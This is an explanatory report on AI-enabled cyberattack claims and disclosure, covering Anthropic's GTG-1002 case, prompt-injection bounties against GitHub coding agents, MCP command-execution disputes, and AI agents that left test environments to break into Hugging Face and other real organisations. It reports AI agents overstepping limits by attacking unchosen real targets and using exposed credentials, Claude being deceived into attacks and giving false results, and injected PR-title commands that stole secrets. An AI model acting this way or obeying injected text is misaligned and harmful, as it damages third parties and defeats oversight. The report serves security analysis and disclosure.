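The full report gives times for two stages of the attack. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude then spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. If the shortest times for Claude and the operator go together, and the longest times do too, the operator accounted for 3 to 5 per cent of the total time in each stage. That is well below Anthropic's figure of 10–20 per cent, so either people spent longer on other stages or Anthropic was measuring something other than time.

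An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A spy spends 40 hours building a framework, then uses an agent to steal customer records from a shipping company. The agent performs 180 of the 200 steps in the attack log. It runs for nine and a half hours, and the spy spends half an hour reading its reports.

The spy made five of the eight choices that shaped the outcome: which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to use a stolen password, which records to take and when to stop. The agent chose which flaw to exploit, which server to search first and which accounts to copy.

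| Measure | Agent | Spy | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the log | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Hours during the attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Hours, including building the framework | 9.5 | 40.5 | 19% |
| The same, if he reuses the framework on 30 companies | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| Choices that shaped the outcome | 3 | 5 | 38% |

All five percentages are correct. The last depends most on judgement, because counting every command as a decision would bring it back to about 90 per cent. But it comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether an AI "ran" an attack.

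Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human labour. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. Any planning, testing or break-ins the attackers did by other means would be missing from its account, which would make Claude's share look larger. Anthropic believed that the group later handed its access to other teams, whose work it presumably could not see either.

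The word "orchestrated" is ambiguous. Anthropic described Claude both as an orchestration system that divided attacks into tasks and as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose logic managed the move from one phase to the next.

News outlets dropped the word "tactical" from their headlines. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* includes the percentage in the claim of a first, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) gives only the top of the range. Live Science reported in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the model was used to "plan and execute" 80–90 per cent of the effort, but people had picked the targets and built the framework.

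### The corrected speed

The shorter account originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is at least hundreds of times slower.

The error in the request rate affected Anthropic's main evidence, because the company had argued that the operation's pace proved the use of an autonomous model. The corrected rate of several requests a second is still too fast for a person to type, so software must have been sending them. But software could send requests at that rate even if a person approved every stage. The corrected rate therefore supports the claim that Claude did most of the labour, but it is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

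The old figure remained in a commentary in SC Media, which quoted "thousands of requests per second" and asked how the attackers had paid for so many. That question arose in large part from Anthropic's mistake.

### No indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. He suggested in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged over them. Anthropic had also named none of the victims or open-source tools, and it did not answer the site's technical questions.

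Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Withholding indicators can be reasonable, since a published list also tells attackers what defenders know. However, The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in a report on another group with suspected links to China, which Volexity believed was using language models. Private sharing may protect the recipients' networks, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word.

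Indicators would also have settled less than the critics implied. A network address or a file fingerprint can help confirm that somebody broke in, but cannot show how much of the break-in Claude directed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful evidence: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to step in. Some of that could help other attackers, but Anthropic could have explained how it calculated its percentage with little risk of doing so.

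### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report gave no evidence for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what he took to be the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work on a Chinese holiday. He also said he could not disclose everything that had pointed Anthropic to China.

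The working hours are weak evidence on their own, because a contractor or a careful impostor could keep the same ones. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't test it without the technical details. Anthropic may well be withholding those details to protect sources or methods, and its attribution could be right, but the public has no way to check it.

Some objections to Anthropic's attribution of the campaign to China were weaker than the attribution itself. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington, but she offered no evidence. One simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the work and the operators expected their cover story to hold.

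### Who gains from the story

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic sells Claude, and a report that Claude did the work of a team of hackers to some extent advertises it. Anthropic also argued that the abilities the attackers had misused made Claude crucial for defence, and it advised security teams to experiment with AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would wipe out open-source models, The Stack reported. He was replying to a US senator alarmed by Anthropic's report. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released the weights of its own models.

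Anthropic admitted in the report that spies had deceived Claude with a fairly simple story, and that Claude had then given them false results. A company that only wanted publicity could have left out the false results. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to ask for more evidence, particularly for the flattering percentage, but it does not show that the company invented the attack.

### How much the sceptics disagreed with Anthropic

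Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make these models do things nobody else could. He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense.

This treats Anthropic's figure as a success rate, but Anthropic was estimating how much of the work the AI did, and it said the results were often wrong. Tentler's wider doubt was reasonable at the time, since developers with no reason to hide their successes were reporting modest gains from AI. But the attackers had built a system for one purpose, and Anthropic would naturally publicise a case in which they had got unusually far.

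Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if only a few of about 30 attacks succeeded. Nobody has published a human team's success rate against the same targets, so there is no baseline for comparison. An attacker who spends only minutes on each stage may also accept a low success rate.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the case looked like "a hybrid model", in which people supervised the critical decisions. She found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Klein's description was close to hers. He told CyberScoop that Claude reported what it had found and waited for a person to review it before testing for weaknesses, and that Anthropic did not consider the operation "fully automatic or fully agentic". He thought the same work would otherwise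 have taken a team of about ten.

Others thought the report important even with these limits. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but was alarmed that AI had largely directed the sequence of steps. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, said the campaign appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. It also noted that nobody knew the operation's impact.

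Wilkes and Mitrokotsa could both be right. Simple scripts can scan a network and try passwords, but they follow steps that somebody wrote in advance. If Claude chose each next step from what it had just found, that was a real change, even with a person approving each stage. Nobody can tell without the logs whether it did so reliably or only when its findings happened to be true.

### What later tests overtook

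Later evidence has made the general doubt about AI capability outdated. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that was small and weakly defended. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

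AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

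Ars Technica wrote in November 2025 that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human involvement "remains elusive". That is no longer true, and nobody can now dismiss a story on the grounds that models cannot do such things. The sceptics were judging a technology that was changing quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

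But a test in late 2026 cannot show what different models did in September 2025. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, whereas GTG-1002 had to trick Claude into cooperating. A misconfiguration also gave the tested models extra access at the start. If anything, the dates give the sceptics some support, because no model had finished even AISI's easier range until about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

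That does not refute Anthropic's account either, because AISI's ranges require a model to complete the whole attack alone, while GTG-1002 had a purpose-built framework and people to catch Claude's mistakes, which made the model's job easier. The later results also don't address the other objections, which concern missing network addresses and an unexplained percentage from 2025.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied ordinary cybercriminals, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that AI had so far widely disrupted the technical side of cybercrime, or that many people were using it to make up for a lack of skill. The study deliberately excluded state hackers, so it cannot test the claims about GTG-1002, but it suggests that the group's methods were unusual up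 to early 2026.

### The September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gave outsiders considerably more to check, but only for newer cases. For several of these, it lists indicators of compromise, including attackers' network addresses, web domains and Telegram groups. It also names malicious programs and some of the operators' aliases. The report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. These partly provide what Easterly had asked for.

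One case has partial support from another company. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that took over hotel guest wifi to infect visitors' devices, and noted that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Readers can compare the two accounts, which they could not do for the 2025 campaign.

Anthropic added no indicators, victims or logs for GTG-1002. It became more cautious about attribution, changing the "Chinese state-sponsored group" of 2025 to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". But it strengthened its claim about autonomy by describing what had been an attack "largely" without human intervention as "autonomous attacks".

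Claims about autonomy in the new cases are still hard to test. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" when criminals took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours. It again did not explain how it had measured the work. But it also wrote that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", a distinction that would have improved the debate a year earlier. A person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

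Anthropic acknowledged choosing the "most notable and novel" cases, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like. Its study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 covers a broader set of cases, though it could only include attackers Anthropic had caught.

### "Reported" and "reportedly"

The AI Incident Database lists the campaign as incident 1263, under the title "Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage". Anthropic's title uses "first reported", which limits the claim of being first to published cases but presents the campaign itself as fact. The database's editors dropped "first" and used "Reportedly" to signal that the event itself is known from someone's account. "State-Linked" is also more cautious than "state-sponsored", but "Autonomous" is stronger than anything Klein was willing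 to say.

The entry has 34 reports attached, including the sceptical articles from Ars Technica and BleepingComputer, so a reader who opens it can find the objections. As with JadePuffer, though, all the press reports drew on one company's account.

Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, presents the attribution to China as fact. Malpedia's *GTG-1002* also describes an 18-month campaign focused on military and energy data, but neither detail appears in Anthropic's report. The length is hard to believe, because Claude Code had been available for less than a year when Anthropic detected the attackers.

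Researchers have also repeated the headline figure. An incident table in *FragBench* (2026), a paper on attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, lists the campaign as "80–90% AI-executed", with a tick in the evidence column. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further, claiming that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". One company's unverified account could not settle the question, although AISI's ranges later came much closer.

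Press reports both overstated and understated the number of victims. CyberScoop opened an otherwise careful article by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* described the attack as "prevented", which would mean there were no victims. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* again confused targets with victims. It said the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count included some that appeared only in the attackers' plans or scans.

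Anthropic's September report calls the group GTG-10002, with an extra zero, so anyone who searches that report for GTG-1002 will find nothing.

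## Agent flaws called expected behaviour

The claims about EchoLeak, JadePuffer and GTG-1002 all drew attention to an event. Calling a flaw expected behaviour can draw attention away from it, and the flaw may never reach the CVE list. A vendor that does this accepts that the attack works but denies that the product is at fault. This is a larger concession than calling the flaw "theoretical", the word that the L0pht hackers mocked in the 1990s.

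### Three bounties and no CVE

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss code, can run automated jobs when someone proposes a change or reports a bug. Some teams now use AI agents for these jobs. An agent that checks proposed changes for security problems may have access to secrets, such as the key to a paid AI service or a token that allows edits to the code. On a public project, almost anyone can write the text that triggers the agent.

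In October 2025 Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported to Anthropic that instructions in the title of a proposed change could take over the company's Claude Code Security Review. The agent read the title, ran the commands in it and posted the results in its review. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. He and researchers at Johns Hopkins University then obtained secrets in similar ways from Google's Gemini CLI Action and from GitHub's Copilot Agent, which had three extra layers of defence. Lyons (2026) first reported the story in April 2026, in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

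All three companies confirmed the finding. Anthropic paid $100 for it and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and Google paid $1,337. GitHub first said that it was a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. By mid-April, none of the three had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. None of them answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are unknown.

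Guan said he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, meaning they had told GitHub to keep running it until they chose another. Pinning is normally sensible because it stops a tampered update from running automatically. But nobody had told these users that Guan had successfully attacked their version, or that a newer one behaved differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that without a CVE, vulnerability scanners would not flag the problem. The users also had no reason to replace keys that somebody might already have taken. An attacker could change the title back to something harmless and delete the agent's message afterwards, so someone glancing at the project might see nothing wrong.

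This complaint applies less to Copilot Agent because it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, where customers presumably cannot keep an old version. Microsoft's 2024 policy of issuing CVEs for critical flaws in hosted software might still have applied, but GitHub, which Microsoft owns, may not have rated this flaw critical or may not follow that policy.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. It also recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributions before the agent runs. A team that followed this advice would have been much safer. However, Anthropic updated that part of the documentation after Guan's report, and a team that had already installed the tool had little reason to read it again. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to claim the exemption in the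 CVE rules for well-documented defaults, especially for a behaviour it had just scored 9.4.

The repairs were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one of its agent's tools and that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's prompt, while both agents kept broad powers. He thought a reworded attack would still work on Anthropic's agent, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

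Guan called his work the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major AI agents from different vendors. Johann Rehberger had already used one pattern, the automatically loading image, against both Microsoft's and Google's assistants in 2023. Guan's claim therefore depends on there being three agents and on defining "agent" to exclude those assistants. The Next Web went further, describing such vulnerabilities as "already being exploited in the wild", but it cited no case of anyone using these three against a victim.

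Warnings can also come from outside the vendor. Microsoft's threat researchers reported that a related Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when an agent processes untrusted material. Competitors have a strong incentive to look for such flaws, but users should not have to rely on competitors to learn about them.

### A feature of the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools such as databases and search engines. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. To connect an agent to a tool on the same computer, software built on MCP reads a configuration that names a program, then starts that program. It starts any program named there, and only afterwards detects whether the program is an MCP tool. This is harmless if the computer's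 owner writes the configuration, but if a product lets strangers write it, they can run any program they like on the computer.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, called a design choice in Anthropic's MCP protocol a critical, systemic vulnerability. OX had asked Anthropic to change the protocol, but Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* noted that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record. The fuller explanation, that the design is a secure default and that developers must check user input, comes from OX's account.

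Anthropic's position is stronger than a single word makes it sound. This part of MCP is meant to start local programs, and anyone who can edit the configuration already has the right to run commands on that computer. Restricting which programs it can start would either break the feature or move the danger into the programs still allowed. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, observed that when a developer downloads a project and opens it in a popular code editor, six kinds of configuration file can run commands. Hirschberg is a co-founder of ARMO, another security company, so both sides had a commercial interest in the argument.

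When a website passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, specialists record the flaw against the website rather than the database language. By that precedent, they should record an entry against each product that let strangers write an MCP configuration, rather than against the protocol.

OX replied that many separate teams had made the same mistake, which suggests that the design makes it likely. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, argued in TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP could block arbitrary commands by default. Developers who needed them would turn on an option whose name stated the danger. That would keep the feature working and make risky code easy to find.

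But OX also proposed building a list of permitted commands into the official development kits, and its own experiments show the limits of that idea. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already restricted which programs a configuration could start. OX got past both by having a permitted program run a forbidden command, which is what Anthropic's defenders predicted. A list of complete commands, with nothing for the user to fill in, would be harder to abuse but would rule out some legitimate uses. OX's claim that a protocol change would have "instantly protected millions" of users is therefore more convincing for some of its proposals than for others.

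Nine days after OX first made contact in January 2026, Anthropic added a note to its security guidance advising developers to use this kind of connection with caution. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". The note helps Anthropic argue that the behaviour is documented, but only for developers who came to MCP after it was added. The number of products with the same mistake is evidence that many earlier developers had not expected the behaviour.

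### How 7,000 servers became 200,000

OX Security had a commercial interest in reporting a large number, because the post that announced the flaw also announced that OX's products could now detect it. In the post, OX reported more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", but did not explain how it reached the last figure.

VentureBeat reported that the researchers had found the 7,000 servers by scanning the internet and had extrapolated to 200,000 "from that ratio", but the article gives only one of the two numbers needed for a ratio. The estimate implies that for every server OX found, more than 27 others were not visible to its scan, perhaps because they were inside company networks. That may be right, but nobody can check it without the missing number. A server that uses this kind of connection is also vulnerable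 only if an outsider has a way to change its configuration.

The download figure is a poor measure of exposure, because one team's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times. The firmer evidence covers far fewer systems. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users, and OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* also reports over 915 publicly accessible installations of LangFlow. JadePuffer's operator had also entered through LangFlow, but by a different flaw.

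The estimate grew as people repeated it. OX Security's promotional page, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, changed "up to 200,000" instances into "200K+ exposed servers", which turned a maximum into a minimum. (The same page gives the downloads as 50 million in one place and 150 million in others.) Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* kept "up to" in its text but dropped it from the headline. TechTalks wrote of more than 200,000 "public servers", although OX had counted only about 7,000 public ones. Even VentureBeat, which had explained the extrapolation, ended by saying that OX had "documented" 200,000 servers.

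Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* gives a more transparent estimate because it states the total behind its percentage. It estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, or 3.1 to 8.6 per cent, contain exploitable flaws. Trend Micro sells security products too, and its figure cannot correct OX's because it counts code collections instead of running servers and includes other kinds of flaw.

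The same dispute led the public record to both overstate and understate the problem. Press reports inflated the number of exposed servers, while the CVE list has no entry for the design that OX blamed. A blog post from that spring, Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, found no confirmed attacks using the flaw.

### What vendors agree to hear about

Guan and OX both chose prominent targets. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked more broadly in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which examines the rules that 264 AI vendors set for people who report flaws. They took the vendors from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research company, then searched for each vendor's policy on its website and on the platforms that run bounty programmes.

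The researchers found that 96 of the vendors (36 per cent) had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their policies. They sorted the vendors into three groups: 46 that explained which AI reports they wanted, 115 that accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 that rejected AI reports or had no channel at all.

The policies that did address AI were most likely to cover familiar kinds of harm. Flaws that broke an ordinary security goal, such as keeping data private, were in scope 91 per cent of the time. The figure was 90 per cent for copying a model and 71 per cent for prompt injection, but only 27 per cent for jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and 17 per cent for hallucination. Going by their written policies, most vendors with a stated position would have accepted Guan's report.

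A policy shows which reports a vendor says it will accept, but the vendor may act differently, and accepting a report does not commit it to telling customers. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all accepted Guan's report and paid for it, so a study of policies would have found little wrong. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 events in the AI Incident Database and found that most events involved harmful content, while vendors and academics focused on technical flaws. Their incident data stop in December 2024, before most of the agent cases described here.

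OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, rounded up eight incidents from early 2026, only one of which had a CVE. Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how often agent incidents get a CVE, and not every incident involves a flaw that CVE would list. But anyone who searched only the CVE list for agent incidents would have missed most of the ones OWASP thought worth discussing.

### The case against an identifier

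A CVE entry is most useful when it identifies one version of a product as unsafe and another as safe. This is rarely possible for prompt injection, because nobody has found a general way to make a language model separate the text it should obey from the text it should only read. An accurate entry might have to list every version of every agent, with no date for a fix. Scanners would then raise the same alarm on every machine, and administrators would learn to ignore it. Vendors can add that the harm an injection does depends on customers, who choose what an agent may read, which secrets it holds and whether a person must approve its actions.

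If each successful prompt received its own identifier, the total would also mostly reflect how long researchers kept trying.

Michael Bargury, who co-founded the agent security company Zenity and demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, argues in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that blocking one prompt does little because another will turn up, "often the same day". He says a vendor who announces a fix therefore gives defenders a false sense of safety. He compares hostile prompts to malware. Researchers quickly publish malware's fingerprint so that everyone can look for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

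This is a good argument against treating every prompt as a vulnerability, but it does not justify silence. Bargury wants demonstrations published so that customers can see the risk they are taking, and he accepts private disclosure of mistakes in an agent's architecture. Guan's report was largely about architecture. He objected that agents handled strangers' text in the same place as powerful tools and secret keys. Anthropic's fix blocked a single tool, which is close to what Bargury warns against.

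The comparison with malware also works against vendors. CVEs cover the operating system flaws that let malware take control, not the malware itself. By the same reasoning, the text in Guan's title would not need a CVE, but a default that let such text reach a company's keys might well deserve one.

### Which flaws get a number

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists many products with the same underlying weakness, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Twelve have a CVE and five do not, though three of those five have not been publicly named. The advisory also gives what it calls a partial list of 13 products whose makers rejected the report, including MCP itself. Some makers replied that their product was meant to run code, some that the developers who used their software were responsible for securing it, and some that the commands ran in a sealed environment away from other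 people's data. OX accepted that last point but noted that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

Several of these cases differ in only one or two respects:

| Product | What the attacker needed | Maker's response | CVE for this flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | To propose a change to the code | Blocked one tool, updated its warning | None by mid-April 2026 |
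| MCP development kits | A product that passed on a stranger's input | Advised caution | No |
| Upsonic | To define a tool for the agent | Added a warning | Yes |
| Windsurf | A user who copied a prompt from a hostile website | No confirmed fix by May 2026 | Yes |
| Cursor, Gemini CLI | A user who also approved an action | Rejected the report | No |
| DocsGPT | To alter a request to the server | Repaired its own website | Yes |
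| Letta | To alter a request to the server | Repaired its own website | No |

The flaw in Upsonic has a CVE identifier even though Upsonic's maker only added a warning, much as Anthropic did. This weakens the claim that a CVE requires a repair. The CVE for a prompt injection flaw in Windsurf, a program for writing code with AI, weakens the claim that such flaws cannot receive one, as EchoLeak's CVE did in 2025.

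The user's approval seems to matter more. In Windsurf, hostile text could change the agent's settings and run a command without the user's approval. Cursor and similar programs required at least one action from the user, which their makers considered enough to make the result the user's choice. This is reasonable if the screen shows what is about to happen, but OX Security found that users could approve a change without knowing what it contained. In that case, the click is weak evidence of consent. OX called the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but, as with EchoLeak, the term describes only the last part of the attack. The victim first had to visit a website and copy text from it.

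A flaw is also more likely to get a CVE if it looks like an ordinary programming error. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three flaws in Anthropic's coding agent that let text run as a command. This kind of mistake is far older than language models, and all three flaws have CVEs. Flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and in Amazon's Strands tools for building agents also have CVEs, so there is clearly no rule that excludes agents from the CVE list.

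The features of the flaw do least to explain why DocsGPT has a CVE and Letta does not. Both hid the dangerous connection type from users but still accepted it in an altered request, and both fixed their own websites while people elsewhere ran copies of the software. The attack on Letta required an account, but so did the one on LiteLLM, which has a CVE. LangFlow has no CVE for this flaw either, although it could be exploited without logging in. OX reported it on 11 January 2026 and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Whether a flaw gets a CVE evidently depends partly on who handles the report and how far they pursue it.

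The records of the listed flaws were also inconsistent. OX announced that it had produced ten CVEs, but its table gave the same CVE number for Bisheng and Jaaz, an error the advisory corrects. VentureBeat included LangFlow and Letta among the products with CVEs from the research, but the advisory marks both as unassigned.

A vendor who thinks a CVE is inappropriate can still publish an advisory, even if prompt injection remains unsolved. For Guan's flaw, the vendor could have listed the affected versions, explained that the agent ran commands and held keys while reading text from strangers, and told users to require approval for outside contributions and replace any exposed keys.

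## The Hugging Face breach and the word "unprecedented"

Calling an incident "unprecedented" implies that nobody could have been ready for it. OpenAI used the word in July 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Over the next ten weeks, people searching old logs and public websites found several earlier cases.

### Two announcements, five days apart

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log and concluded that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely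 downloadable model without restrictions. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had reduced some of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model and was testing how well they could attack software. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

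One news report said that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer worried about its data, received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and connected the two events on 20 July. If that is right, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done for most of those five days.

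The known scope of the incident grew as OpenAI investigated. On 28 July the company added that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services, and for "a few accounts" during other tests. It also said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to sell. By 26 August it was reporting that agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A database entry written in July would therefore understate the severity unless somebody updated it.

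### How the claim lost its qualifiers

Hugging Face's first statement compared the intrusion only with the company's own experience, calling it different from anything "we had handled before". In OpenAI's announcement five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". On 25 July, he wrote that "the first autonomous agent cyber attack is an unprecedented event" and deserved an unprecedented response, as quoted in IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences.

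Within nine days, a claim that the breach was new to one company had become a claim that it was new to the world, though nobody had published a search for earlier cases. OpenAI was still investigating when its spokesperson repeated the word "unprecedented" to Fortune (2026) on 24 July.

Three days later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) described the attack as the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". Sysdig had made JadePuffer public on 1 July, and the title of the industry body's own paper on that attack called it the "First Autonomous Agentic Ransomware Campaign". If JadePuffer was autonomous, the Hugging Face attack was not the first publicly documented one.

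The word "autonomous" suits the Hugging Face case better than it suits JadePuffer, where a person chose the victim. OpenAI's staff had told the models to attack software in a test, but the agents chose Hugging Face as an outside target themselves. Hugging Face's phrase "end to end" was more accurate than the company could have known when it wrote it.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April.

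In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. In one incident, the made-up company Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

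Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, the April case might never have become public.

The Claude incident is also a precedent for the Hugging Face breach if the comparison covers any attack in which an AI laboratory's own model, during a test, enters the systems of an organisation that nobody had chosen as a target. OpenAI could answer that this comparison is too broad. Anthropic itself stressed that Claude had used basic techniques and an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited previously unknown flaws. Those differences are a good reason to call the Hugging Face attack more sophisticated, but "unprecedented" suggests that nothing like it had happened before.

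### The date of the event and the date of the news

The Hugging Face breach came first among these cases in order of publication, but only fourth in order of occurrence.

| Case | When it happened | When those running the agents identified it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents use exposed Hugging Face user credentials | 13 and 26 May | By 26 August | 26 August |
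| OpenAI agents enter Australian government websites | June | Mid-August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

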